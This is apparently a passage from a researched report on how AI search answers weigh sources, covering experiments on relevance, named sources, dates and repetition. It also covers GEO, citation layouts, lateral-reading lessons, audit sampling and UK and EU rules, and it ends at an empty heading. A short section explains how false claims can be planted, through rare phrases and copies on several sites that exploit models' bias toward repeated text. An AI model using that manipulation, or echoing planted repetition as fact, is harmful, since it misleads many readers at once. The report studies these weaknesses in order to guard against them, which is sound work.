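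In this account, most judgement of quality happens in the ranking, before the model reads anything. The model works from snippets, so it may never see the "About" page or funding statement that a fact-checker would look for. Agnoli and colleagues also raised the possibility that the system finds some cited pages only after the model has written the text, and this account does not rule it out.

None of these steps covers what the model does when two retrieved pages contradict each other. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) gives a partial answer. Google sets a higher bar for reliable sources on subjects that affect people's health or money, though it does not define that bar. If the vast majority of web content takes one view of a topic, an AI Mode response may reflect that imbalance. Google also trains AI Mode's model by rewarding statements that are likely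 to be accurate and that its inputs support. Rewarding agreement with the inputs should improve claim fidelity, but it does not teach the model to discount an unreliable page.

### Conflicting pages without names

To study how models weigh conflicting pages, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected contentious yes-or-no questions and searched Google for pages on each side. One question was whether aspartame, an artificial sweetener, is linked to cancer. A paragraph for "yes" reported a study that found a 13% higher cancer risk among people who consumed a lot of artificial sweeteners. A paragraph for "no" quoted sweetener and drinks trade associations attacking a cancer agency's review. A careful reader would notice that the study was only observational and that the critics had a financial interest.

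The researchers gave a model one paragraph from each side of a question and recorded which answer it chose. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave that paragraph's answer. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, because models tend to favour one position in the prompt. For Llama 2, one of five models in the study, the set had 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs.

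Wan and colleagues then edited the paragraphs. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question, and repeated the question, raised the win rate substantially. Adding references or making the text sound more confident tended to leave the win rate unchanged or lower it slightly. The models, which included GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, relied heavily on relevance to the query and largely ignored the signs of quality that people look for.

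Ignoring references may be reasonable for a model, since references led several historians in the lateral reading study to trust a website they shouldn't have. But an opening line that repeats the question is even easier to add than a reference list, and it doesn't indicate whether the page is accurate.

The paragraphs in the experiment also came without web addresses, dates or page headings, so a model could identify the publisher only if the text mentioned it. Knowing the publisher was what had helped fact-checkers most.

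### Adding a publisher's name

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested names by inventing them. They gave 13 models two tables about a fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to say which version was right. Both versions were plausible, and no model could have learned the answer in training. The researchers then attributed each table to a made-up government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media account, such as @GrantedMortal7505. They measured the effect of the names like this:

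source preference = P(answer A | sources named) − P(answer A | no sources named)

If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources, and 65% when A comes from a newspaper and answer B from a social media account, its preference for the newspaper is 15 percentage points.

All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one labelled as having no source. When both tables had sources, the models overall ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the models ranked both government and newspapers above both individuals and social media accounts. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

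People who use the reputation and endorsement heuristics judge sources much as the models do. This is a reasonable default, but it has exceptions. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. They also point out that lobbyists can capture institutions.

The ranking has another problem: none of the agencies or newspapers existed, so the models could only respond to how their names sounded. They might therefore rank the American College of Pediatricians highly because its name also sounds like an institution's.

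Real names can have an even stronger effect. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found that models favour particular news outlets, academic sources and shops, sometimes regardless of the content. These preferences varied with the model, the task and how the researchers presented the source. The researchers suggest that models have absorbed the public's view of well-known names, but they did not establish the cause. They take no position on whether the preferences are desirable, which depends on how well a source's public reputation reflects its accuracy.

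These results are compatible with those of Wan and colleagues, whose models were given only the text. A search system may behave more like one experiment or the other, depending partly on whether it tells the model who published each snippet, which is not clear from the steps Schwartz quotes.

### A newer date

Some search systems use a language model to reorder the passages they have retrieved. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and Chen (2025) tested seven models on this task after adding artificial publication dates to otherwise unchanged passages from two standard test collections. All seven moved passages with recent dates up the ranking. The average date of the top ten passages shifted up to 4.78 years later, and some passages moved as many as 95 places. When the models compared two equally relevant passages, the added dates reversed up to 25% of their choices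 on average.

A recent date matters much more for a query about a train timetable than for one about the boiling point of ethanol. In Fallis and Frické's study of pages about children's fevers, out-of-date content was not linked to inaccuracy. Publishers can also change a date in seconds, so a system that rewards new dates encourages them to do so without updating the page.

### Repetition

Schuster and colleagues next tested the models' most favoured source, a government agency, against their least favoured, a social media account, and repeated the social media account's claim.

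| What the model saw against one government table | Average shift towards social media | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two accounts | 33.9 points | All models favoured social media |
| One table with both accounts named above it | 6.2 points | Models kept to the government |
| Two identical tables from the same account | 30.0 points | All models favoured social media |

Two accounts that agree are better evidence than one if they are independent. But naming a second account had little effect on the models unless the table also appeared twice, and repeating the table had a large effect even when the same account had posted both copies. The models therefore responded mostly to repeated text rather than to the number of sources. By Goldman's reasoning, a copy that would appear whether or not the claim is true adds no evidence, yet a copy influenced these models more than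 a government agency's name did.

People have a similar weakness, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. They rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it once before. A reader who sees the same paragraph on two websites can notice that the wording matches, but an AI answer rewrites both pages, which hides the copying.

Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking of the sources. Training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to answer as the original would have if nothing had been repeated. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points when government and social media sources disagreed. The original model had favoured the government by only 3.4 points when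 nothing was repeated, so a single repetition had mattered about ten times as much as the type of source. After training, the preference for government rose to 9.1 points. The training examples had used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so the model had learned something more general than a rule about particular sources.

In this experiment, a program could have deleted the duplicate tables. Real-world copies are harder to remove because publishers reword them, and deleting every page that agrees with another would also remove genuine corroboration.

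### Disagreement and doubt

When pages conflict and nothing favours either side, the right answer is that the question is open. Schuster and colleagues gave the models a third option, "Can't be answered". When the tables came without sources, the models had no basis for choosing between them, yet eight of the 13 gave this option an average probability below 10%, and only one, Qwen2.5 32B, gave it more than 50%. Most models would therefore have picked a side almost arbitrarily. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports a related weakness. Models' confidence tended to fall when they received evidence against the correct answer, but the effect was not statistically significant.

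An AI answer from a model that rarely admits a conflict will leave out many disagreements that a results page would have shown.

### Rating a source and using the rating

A model may rate a source as unreliable when asked and still follow it in an answer. Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible, such as a newspaper called Melvidra News Press or a man called Matthew Chen, and compared the replies with the models' choices between conflicting tables. They tested 13 models on 15 contrasts between sources, for a total of 195 cases. In 139 cases, the model's stated preference was in the same direction as its choices but significantly stronger. In 38 cases, about one in five, the stated preference was the opposite of the one shown in its choices.

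Models' ratings of text were even less informative. Wan and colleagues asked models to score how convincing each paragraph was from 1 to 5, and the scores correlated little with the win rates.

A chatbot's rating of a news site's reliability therefore doesn't establish how much weight its answers give that site. Schuster and colleagues used fictional sources, which have no track record, so their experiment cannot show whether models can identify unreliable real news sites, or how closely models' ratings match those of professional raters such as NewsGuard. Even ratings that matched the experts' perfectly would help readers only if the model applied them when writing answers.

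### Whether newer models do better

Dates swayed larger models less, though none of the seven ignored them. Repetition made all 13 models switch sides regardless of size, from one with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) to two with more than 70 billion. Schuster and colleagues tested newer models than Wan and colleagues did, but the two experiments measured different things, so they do not show whether models improved.

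All of these models are now old. Google announced an update to Search based on its Gemini 4 Hydrogen model in November 2026, after these experiments. Schuster and colleagues also made the models choose immediately between labelled answers, without step-by-step reasoning. A current model that reasons before it answers might detect that two passages are copies, so the exact effect sizes probably do not apply to today's AI answers. Developers can still look for the specific weaknesses found in these experiments, and the training result suggests that they can reduce them.

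### Pages written for the model

Publishers want AI answers to cite them, and an industry now offers to help. Its methods are called generative engine optimisation (GEO), after a framework that Aggarwal and colleagues proposed. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) describes how Aggarwal's team measured how visible websites were in AI answers, changed the content of pages, and reported statistically significant gains.

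In May, Google (2026) announced a guide for website owners, partly to correct misconceptions about GEO. The guide lists popular techniques that Google considers unnecessary, such as adding special files for AI systems, breaking pages into small chunks, and rewriting text in a style meant for machines. Publishing a separate page for every related query the model might generate violates Google's spam policy if the main purpose is to manipulate results. Google uses milder wording for arranging fake mentions of a product on other sites, saying it "isn't as helpful as it might seem".

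Google has an interest in discouraging such techniques whether or not they work. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, adding one line made a paragraph more likely to win, which gives some reason to think rewriting can help. But the model was given every paragraph in that experiment. On Google, a page must first rank well enough for the system to retrieve it, and the added line may not help with that.

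Publishers also have trouble telling whether a technique has worked. Sielinski sent Perplexity, Gemini and OpenAI's SearchGPT 200 queries on each of three topics (running gear, bird feeders and multivitamins), and repeated them daily for nine days and at ten-minute intervals. The cited sites changed from run to run, although the pages hardly changed. In one sample of SearchGPT answers about running gear, *Runner's World* received 6% of citations, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 8%. If its share rose to 7.5% after a rewrite, the rise could easily be due to chance. Sielinski criticises Aggarwal and colleagues for reporting their gains without confidence intervals, which makes it hard to know how many of those gains exceeded this variation.

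Search engine optimisation, the older practice of getting pages to rank highly, created the same kind of contest. People who made bad pages could copy whatever features raised a page's ranking, just as they could copy the cues readers used. But anyone who opened a deceptive page that ranked well could still judge it for themselves, and might notice an odd address or a screen full of advertisements. So few readers open the pages behind an AI answer that a deceptive page has to get past only the system.

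### How planted content gets through

Bad content can reach an answer without anyone planting it. In *AI Overviews*, a blog post from May 2024, Google acknowledged that people had shared odd and erroneous Overviews soon after the feature's US launch, along with many faked screenshots. 9to5Google reports that Google responded by limiting its use of user-generated content that could offer misleading advice. By March 2025, Google had also added spam protection specifically for Overviews, improved its detection of satire, and tried to show fewer Overviews for queries with little good material. In December 2025, an Overview still took the result of a boxing match from a satirical Facebook account.

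That joke reached Google's answer by accident, but someone who wants a false claim to appear can make that more likely. They can use an unusual phrase, because a search for it will retrieve mostly the pages that use it, as "engineered famine" did in the search experiments by Aslett and colleagues. They can also put copies on several sites, which may lead the model to give the claim more weight. Corroboration offers little protection at the last stage, because the planted pages do support the claim and may be the only pages that do.

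This account combines results from separate experiments, and live systems have spam filters that the laboratory models lacked. Schuster and colleagues nevertheless cite a 2024 NewsGuard report on disinformation in chatbots as a sign that the weakness they found with repetition also exists outside the laboratory. Well-covered subjects should be much harder to manipulate, because planted pages have to outrank hundreds of others.

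### One reader for everyone

In principle, a language model could read laterally better than any person. It can run several searches at once and compare dozens of pages in seconds, and it does not get bored. If a system looked up the publisher of every page before using it, all its readers would benefit from a check that most of the students in the Stanford studies never made.

Google's published account does not describe a step that checks who runs a website. In its example about lawn weeds, the related searches are about herbicides and prevention. Google's ranking signals may contain a stored judgement of each site, which could serve a similar purpose, but outsiders can't inspect it.

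Relying on one system also leads people to make the same errors. Suppose 1,000 people each judge 100 questions independently and get about 20% of them wrong. On a typical question, about 200 people are wrong, and the other 800 can correct them. If everyone instead accepts the answers of a system that is wrong 5% of the time, total errors fall by three-quarters, but all 1,000 people get the same five questions wrong. Anyone who can predict or cause those errors can reach many more people than a single deceptive web page used to.

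Readers did not judge sources independently before AI answers either, since most of them used the same search engine and favoured its top results. AI answers also vary, because citations change from run to run and different services use different pages. But the way models judge sources may vary less than their citations do. The 13 models came from four model families, and their rankings of the four source types agreed closely, with a score of 0.74, where 1 means identical rankings. Someone who checks one chatbot's answer with another may therefore be relying on a second model that also gives too much weight to repeated claims.

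A provider can correct a shared weakness for all its users at once, as the retrained Gemma model suggests, while each person has to learn separately to discount copies. But the provider has to discover the weakness first, and readers are less likely to report a wrong answer when they have all received the same one.

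## Can readers be given back the means to judge sources?

Designers can restore some of the cues that an AI answer removes, and teachers can show people how to use them. Both aim to improve judgement, but many experiments measure weaker outcomes, such as how often people look at a source.

### What people missed in AI answers

In *Search Engines in the AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) watched 21 people, mostly doctoral students and researchers, use Google and one of three AI search services (Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat). In 90-minute sessions, they asked questions from their own fields, where they could recognise a poor answer, and questions on debated topics such as whether zoos should exist.

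All 21 participants complained that the answers lacked detail and that some cited pages did not support the text. Nineteen found answers to debate questions one-sided, 18 wanted citations for claims that had none, and 17 disliked being unable to choose or remove sources. Twelve noticed that pages listed as separate sources had the same content. Perplexity showed five sources with every answer but cited only 2.6 of them on average, which made its research look broader than it was.

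The researchers turned these complaints into 16 design recommendations. An answer should show which passage supports a claim, identify the type of source, and distinguish retrieved information from text the model generated from its training. Expert sources should take priority over blogs, even when the blogs rank higher. Readers should be able to remove sources, and the system should indicate when it cannot find an answer.

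These wishes come from unusually well-informed people and are based on systems from 2024. They don't show that other readers would use the features or judge answers better with them.

### Where to put the links

He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, compared several ways of presenting sources. They asked 394 American adults to question a chatbot about a policy issue, such as universal health care, and then write a short essay. The chatbot searched the web for everyone, but one group saw no sources. The other groups saw each source's title, domain and a snippet in one of four layouts:

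- a list that stayed hidden until the reader clicked a button
- a card that appeared when the cursor rested on a citation
- a footer that listed the sources below each reply
- a sidebar that showed each source level with its citation

People with the footer or sidebar hovered over sources about 25 times on average, and people with the hidden list or hover card four or five times. Some of this hovering may have been accidental, since a cursor can cross a visible source on its way elsewhere. Few people clicked on a source. People with the hidden list clicked most, averaging 0.85 clicks each, and people with the hover card clicked least, averaging 0.32, perhaps because they had already learned as much as they wanted from the card.

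The layouts had little effect on how credible or useful people found the chatbot. Their effect on how much people said they had learned depended on the number of citations. Compared with showing no sources, the sidebar changed the logarithm of the odds of a higher self-rated gain in knowledge by this amount:

−1.93 + 0.08 × number of citations

The effect on knowledge is negative below about 24 citations and positive above that. For the footer, the effect changes from negative to positive at about 26. Conversations in He and Liu's next experiment, which used the same AI model, contained about 26 citations. If conversations in the first experiment contained a similar number, the average effect on knowledge was close to zero.

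He and Liu also conclude that the sidebar made people agree more with the claims they were researching. But the coefficient behind this conclusion (1.89) appears to apply to a conversation with no citations, where the sidebar would be empty. At 26 citations, the fitted effect is about a sixth as large. This decline with citation count was not statistically significant, so it is unclear how much visible sources persuade people.

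*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) tested the four layouts again with 372 people. This time everyone watched a video about how to use the sources and had to cite at least four of them in the essay.

| Layout | Hovers over source details | Times people opened a source | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden list | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 s |
| Hover card | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 s |
| Footer | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 s |
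| Sidebar | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 s |

These are averages per person, and a few people who read for a long time probably raised the reading times. The hidden list led to the most reading but the fewest hovers, so hovering is a poor measure of how carefully people check. People with the hover card opened a source only 1.2 times on average, so they must have cited most of their sources after seeing no more than a title, a domain and a snippet.

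With the hidden list and the hover card, people opened sources four to five times as often as in the first experiment. The need to cite sources therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the layout.

An automated grader also scored the essays for critical thinking. As the chatbot gave more citations, people with the sidebar scored higher on combining sources than people with the hidden list, starting at about 22 citations. He and Liu suggest that people with the sidebar didn't have to remember where each piece of evidence was. But people's own questions partly determined how many citations they got, so the result does not show that adding citations to a sidebar would improve critical thinking. The layouts had no significant effect on trust.

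### Explanations, labels and ratings

*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) tested whether explanations help people recognise the better of two answers. Crowd workers read two answers to the same question. An AI system had written the better one from relevant pages, and the other from partly relevant pages or from the model's memory alone. The workers said which answer they trusted more, then chose again after seeing an explanation of each.

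People trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations, and in 165 with them. Three types of explanation each appeared in 100 comparisons. Links from each statement to a supporting passage moved people from the worse answer to the better one 27 times, a list of supporting passages did so 23 times, and a note on how fully the answer covered the topic did so 19 times. These differences could be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that the links work best.

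The overall improvement is large, but only 21 people took part, and six of them made 180 of the 300 comparisons. The explanations also made the choice easier than usual, because some of the weaker answers were labelled as having no traceable origin. Even so, people did not prefer the better answer in 45% of comparisons. Some chose the weaker one because it was clearer or more practical, and some considered sources irrelevant to matters of opinion. Every explanation was also true, whereas a real system would have to detect its own weak answers before it could warn readers about them.

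An inaccurate label can mislead people. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's reply about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. They randomly varied whether the reply was correct and whether it came with a confidence rating, source icons, both or neither. On a 5-point scale, people rated correct replies about 0.15 points more accurate than wrong ones. They rated replies marked high-confidence about 0.15 points more accurate than those marked low-confidence, even though the marking was unrelated to correctness. Source icons did not clearly change accuracy ratings, but nobody could click on them, so the experiment tested only the appearance of having sources.

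People also disagree about what a confidence rating means. In interviews with eight chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that came from the cited source. One participant thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

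Rating each cited publisher would save readers from looking it up, but many links would have no rating. Media Bias/Fact Check had rated fewer than one in five of the domains that Aral and colleagues found in AI Overviews. Readers might also take a publisher's good rating as support for a claim that the cited page does not contain. The publisher's name, unlike a rating, is available for almost every page, and the fact-checkers in the Stanford study needed that name to begin their search.

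### Contested claims

Aral and colleagues recommend linking every substantial claim to a specific passage and putting a badge on contested claims. They write that such signals reduce overreliance, and cite experiments in which Spatharioti and colleagues had people choose between SUVs. But those experiments used colour to mark figures in which the model had low confidence. A model can have high confidence in a claim that experts dispute, so the SUV results are not evidence that badges on contested claims work.

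There is better evidence that AI answers hide disagreement. *Search Engines in an AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study with 21 participants, includes an automated audit of the same three services. Between 50% and 80% of the services' answers to leading questions on debated topics gave only one side, usually the one the question favoured. Participants had also noticed one-sided answers, even when the cited pages discussed both sides.

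Presenting two sides can also mislead readers. Some of Google's answers about 15-minute cities treated a conspiracy theory as one side of a legitimate debate. Readers can judge a disagreement better if the answer names the people who hold each view and includes their evidence, because readers can then look up those people and their interests.

### Lessons in lateral reading

Breakstone and colleagues review earlier trials in which middle-school, high-school and college students became better at evaluating websites after teachers taught them fact-checkers' strategies in person. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, by Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, reports one of the larger trials, which took place in government classes across an urban school district. Education Week (2020) describes what appears to be an early version, with about 460 students in six high schools. Half the schools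 used six lessons on lateral reading and related skills, while the others taught their normal course. Students took a test at the start and end of the semester.

The Digital Inquiry Group reports that students who received the lessons it publishes became significantly better at judging the credibility of online content. A statistically significant gain can still be small. In the national test of high-school students, only 4% discovered a climate website's ties to the fossil fuel industry, so even if lessons doubled that share, 92% would still miss those ties.

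The number of schools also limits what such a trial can show, since students at one school have teachers and surroundings in common. If each school has m students, and a share ρ of the variation in scores is between schools, n students provide about as much information as this many students assigned individually:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 460 students in six schools and an intraclass correlation of ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is about 54. The test at the start of the semester recovers some of the lost precision because researchers can compare students' gains.

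Teachers have begun to adapt lateral reading to AI answers. In the Digital Inquiry Group's lesson *AI Chatbot Claims*, students learn how chatbots produce information and then investigate a chatbot's claims. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* is a similar 60-minute lesson offered through Stanford. Neither source reports a trial, so the closest evidence of how well these lessons might work is the results from lessons about websites.

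A student checking a website can look up its publisher, but an AI answer may combine material from several publishers or name none. The student may therefore search for the claim instead, as people did in experiments by Aslett and colleagues, where searching increased belief in false articles. Students would stay closer to the fact-checkers' method if they opened the page cited for the claim, checked that it made the claim, and then looked up who ran the site.

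*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports a trial of a short workshop for students aged about 13 to 15, who solved science problems with the help of a language model. The workshop improved how they managed their use of the model. But the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random, and the final analysis included only 116 of the 162 students who started. Using a chatbot more carefully on a science problem is also different from recognising an unreliable source.

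A chatbot could do some of the teaching. A 2026 paper co-written by David Elsweiler describes one that guides people in evaluating information instead of giving them answers. In a randomised trial with 261 people, users engaged deeply with it. This is encouraging, but deep engagement doesn't necessarily lead to better judgements.

### Opening two primary sources

Aral and colleagues propose a "two-click rule" for decisions about health, money, law or civic matters, under which people open at least two of the primary sources behind an AI answer before acting on it. They did not test this rule of thumb.

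The time it takes depends on how carefully people read. In He and Liu's 2026 experiment, people kept a source open for about 7 to 12 seconds at a time. Two such visits would take less than half a minute, which is long enough to see the publisher and date but rarely long enough to check a claim. The fact-checkers needed an average of almost three and a half minutes just to find out who was behind minimumwage.com.

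Suppose that checking two sources properly takes five minutes. Aral and colleagues estimate that people search the web about four times a day, so checking every search would take about 122 hours a year. If only one search in twenty leads to an important decision, checking just those would take about six hours, which seems a reasonable amount of time to spend to avoid one bad medical or financial decision.

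Even readers who follow the rule will miss many errors. Google's health answers cited 8.5 sources on average. If an answer misreports one of eight sources, a reader who opens two at random has a 25% chance of opening the misreported one. Readers will do much better by opening the pages linked to the claim that matters, provided the links are next to the claims they support.

A claim with no support is harder to detect. One Overview's advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head was on none of the cited pages, but a parent who read two of them might assume it was on a third. Many cited pages are also not primary sources, so a reader may have to follow a link from a health website to the original study, then work out what it found. Two pages that repeat the same press release would satisfy the rule, but the second would add no independent evidence.

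Few people are likely to follow the rule unprompted. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, 39% said they double-check answers when the subject is important or high-stakes, and only 14 people said they always do.

People are also less careful when an answer agrees with them. Participants in the study by Venkit and colleagues clicked on an average of 0.48 citations when their question favoured their own view, compared with 1.72 when it favoured the opposite view. Both averages were below two even though the participants were experts under observation. People seem least likely to apply the rule to answers they want to believe, where it would be most useful.

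Aral and colleagues want schools, hospitals and courts to make the rule official policy, and to keep a record of any AI answer that influences a decision, along with its citations. Teachers can go further and require students to explain their checks. In one condition of the classroom experiment *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human-GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* (2026), students had to evaluate AI output against course materials and justify whatever they used. Such a justification is harder to fake than a list of links. He and Liu required four citations, and people with the hover card provided them while opening few of the sources.

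### If only a few readers check

The main objection to all these remedies is that cues can't protect readers who don't use them. In Pew's browsing records, readers clicked on cited sources in only about 1% of visits, which makes this a serious objection to adding more links.

A few readers who check the links in AI answers can protect those who never click them. If a reader finds that a cited page contradicts an answer and reports it, the provider can correct the answer for everyone who asks later. Visible links also help journalists and researchers find such errors.

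Readers are more likely to report an error when more people see the same answer. Suppose 1% of readers open the page behind a wrong claim, half of those notice the error, and a tenth of those report it. The provider then gets an average of one report for every 2,000 people who read the claim. If 100,000 people read it, the provider would get about 50 reports, though on average about 2,000 people would read the claim before the first report arrived. If only 20 people read it, the chance of any report would be about 1%.

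Popular questions are therefore much better protected than unusual ones, such as a long description of someone's symptoms or legal problem, which may be unique. Answers also change as the system retrieves different pages, so correcting one response may not help the next person who words the question differently. To help that person, the provider has to correct the cause, such as an unreliable page or the model's tendency to favour repeated claims.

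Reporting an error also doesn't guarantee a correction. Tech Policy Press' *How AI-Driven Search May Reshape Democracy, Economics, and Human Agency* argues that there is no ready way to correct a flawed AI Overview, such as one that misstates a public park's rules. The error's origin may be hard to trace even when the answer has links. The park's managers could spot the mistake at once, but they can edit only their own website, and the provider controls the answer.

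## What should be checked on the readers' behalf?

Only the provider can change an AI answer, so anyone who wants to protect readers has to check the provider as well as the pages it cites. For each cue that readers have lost, someone else could make a corresponding check on their behalf.

| Cue readers have lost | Check on the provider |
|---|---|
| A site's reputation | Audits of which sources the system selects |
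| Disagreement between results | Tests on contested questions |
| Advertising on the page | Disclosure of commercial influence |
| Date | Tests of whether answers are current |
| A named publisher | Liability for false statements and a duty to correct them |

When readers recognised a domain in search results, they could use it to judge that particular page. An audit of source selection averages over thousands of pages, so it can show that a system is getting worse but not which answer to doubt.

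An auditor can test for hidden disagreement by asking about a dispute in neutral words and in each side's words, then comparing the answers with the cited pages. Answers can omit even small conflicts. One Overview called *Good Grief* Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a film director, although Xu and colleagues found that its cited pages disagreed about whether the film came out in 2023 or 2024. The test also needs questions where the evidence clearly favors one side. Otherwise a system could score well by presenting two sides of everything, including conspiracy theories.

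Labels on paid items don't show whether advertisers influence the unpaid text. Providers could disclose whether the systems that choose sources use any data about advertisers. Auditors could also ask for product recommendations before and after a company starts advertising, and check whether the answers begin to favour it over similar companies. They would need shopping queries for this, because ads were rare in the trending queries that Xu and colleagues ran. Only 164 of the 7,583 pages with an Overview also carried a sponsored search ad.

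Tests of whether answers are up to date should mix questions whose answers have just changed with questions whose answers haven't, because some models favour new pages even when age doesn't matter. Auditors also need to know what the system read when it answered, because live information soon changes. When Xu and colleagues left out queries about fast-changing information such as school closures, the share of supported claims about jobs and education rose from 76.9% to 87.7%.

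### How many claims to check

Suppose an auditor expects 11% of claims to lack support, as Xu and colleagues found, and wants to estimate the rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The number of independently sampled claims needed is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

Here p is the expected rate (0.11) and E is the margin of error (0.01), so the required sample is about 3,760 claims. Halving the margin to 0.005 would take four times as many.

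Claims from the same answer are not independent, because they share sources and are written together. If the system confuses two companies, every sentence about one of them may be wrong. With m claims per answer and a correlation of ρ between them, the auditor has to multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the same correction used when sampling pupils from the same school.

The Overviews contained about 13 claims each. If ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 2.2, and the auditor needs about 8,300 claims from roughly 640 answers. That value of ρ is a reasonable guess because it predicts a result close to what Xu and colleagues found, which was that 41.9% of Overviews had no unsupported claim. For answers with 13 claims, the beta-binomial, a standard model of clustered errors, predicts 38% if ρ is 0.1 and 22% if errors are independent.

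The auditor could instead check one random claim from each of 3,760 answers. This more than halves the number of claims to check but requires almost six times as many answers, so it suits audits where people check claims by hand and answers are easy to collect.

Results for a single subject need a large sample of their own. The 5.2% rate of unsupported claims in health comes from 74 Overviews. If each Overview had 13 claims, with the same correlation between them, the margin of error is about two points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 7%.

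The true overall rate could be as low as about 5%, rather than 11%, depending on the social media and video pages that the researchers couldn't read. The margin of error from sampling is only about 0.3 points with 98,020 claims, even after allowing for clustering, so access to those pages would improve the estimate far more than another 100,000 claims.

### Rare and serious errors

An average can also hide the errors that matter most. If a certain kind of error occurs in a share p of claims, the chance of meeting at least one in n independent claims is:

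1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of claims contain an error, an auditor who checks 299 claims has a 95% chance of encountering at least one. If an error such as a dangerous drug dose appears in one claim in 10,000, the auditor would need to check about 30,000 claims for the same chance, and would need someone with enough medical knowledge to recognise it.

Such errors are also harder to find when they cluster. Suppose the auditor checks all 299 claims in 23 answers, and the 1% of claims that are wrong always occur three to an answer. About 4.3% of answers then contain an error, and the chance of finding at least one is 64%, compared with 95% without clustering.

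A targeted test uses questions likely to produce serious errors, such as those about children's symptoms, drug doses or phrases that appear mainly on unreliable sites. If 5% of the claims in such a set are wrong, checking 59 independent claims gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The auditor chose these questions for their difficulty, so estimating how often ordinary readers encounter such errors also requires a random sample.

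### Proposals for regular reporting

Aral and colleagues want AI platforms to publish quarterly statistics by country and topic, including how often AI answers appear, how long they are, how many sources they cite, how often people click on those sources, and how many errors the companies find in their own tests. They also want regulators to require the largest platforms to publish audited "Answer Engine Transparency" reports, which would add the rate of unsupported claims and the number of complaints on each topic. Such reports would have shown the jump in AI answers about Covid, which outsiders could measure only by running the same queries a year apart.

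Aral and colleagues also propose a "link-out floor" for public health, civic information and emergencies. AI answers on these subjects would have to include a minimum number of links to varied sources, visible without scrolling. A fast appeals process would handle complaints that the system was neglecting authoritative sources.

Requiring a minimum number of references would have affected the Covid answers, half of which had none. But a provider can meet that requirement with links that don't support the text. Citations raise trust even when nobody opens them, so unless someone also tests whether the links support the claims, the requirement could make readers more confident in answers that are no more accurate.

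Xu and colleagues ask Google to explain more clearly when Overviews appear, to publish performance targets for each category of query, and to give independent auditors an interface or a data-sharing agreement. They had to do substantial engineering work to get a 40-day snapshot of a system that answers billions of queries a day.

Targets by category would let people hold Google to a stricter standard on medicine than on celebrity news, but they could also distort the answers. A system can reduce its unsupported claims by making fewer or vaguer claims, and the audit by Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported even if a page backed it only in broad terms. A health target would therefore also need a measure of completeness, such as the physicians' marking schemes that Agnoli and colleagues used.

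Aral and colleagues compare regular independent audits to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. A fixed set of questions lets auditors compare one year with the next, but companies may tune their systems to a test they know in advance, so auditors should keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

### Rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines, including Google Search. The detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as risks to public health or elections, and a national regulator decides whether to forward the request to the company. Researchers might ask which pages an AI system retrieved but didn't cite. The company can object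 that the data would reveal trade secrets. Article 40 sets no standard of accuracy for the system's answers.

In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode. It concerns whether Google treats publishers fairly, which affects readers only indirectly.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) went further on 3 June 2026, when it imposed its first conduct requirement on Google, according to the law firm Steptoe in *The Tiger Awakes*. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to give publishers effective control over the use of their search content in generative AI and to explain clearly how it uses that content. Google must also attribute publishers' material clearly, with an easily spotted link, and give publishers data on how people engage with it, according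 to the British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction*.

Google told the CMA that it would need the full nine-month implementation period to offer controls for individual pages, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today*.

A second requirement, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), followed on 17 June. It obliges Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features. Google must also be open about how it ranks results and give publishers a way to raise concerns. In September the CMA consulted on a further requirement about user choice, and published the responses on 26 October (CMA's *Google's general search services* (2026)).

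The UK rules should make it easier for readers to see whose material an answer uses, which restores part of one cue for judging sources. The rules don't require the answer to report that material correctly. Publishers are well placed to notice when an answer misreports their pages, but data on views and clicks won't show them what the answer said.

### The Munich ruling

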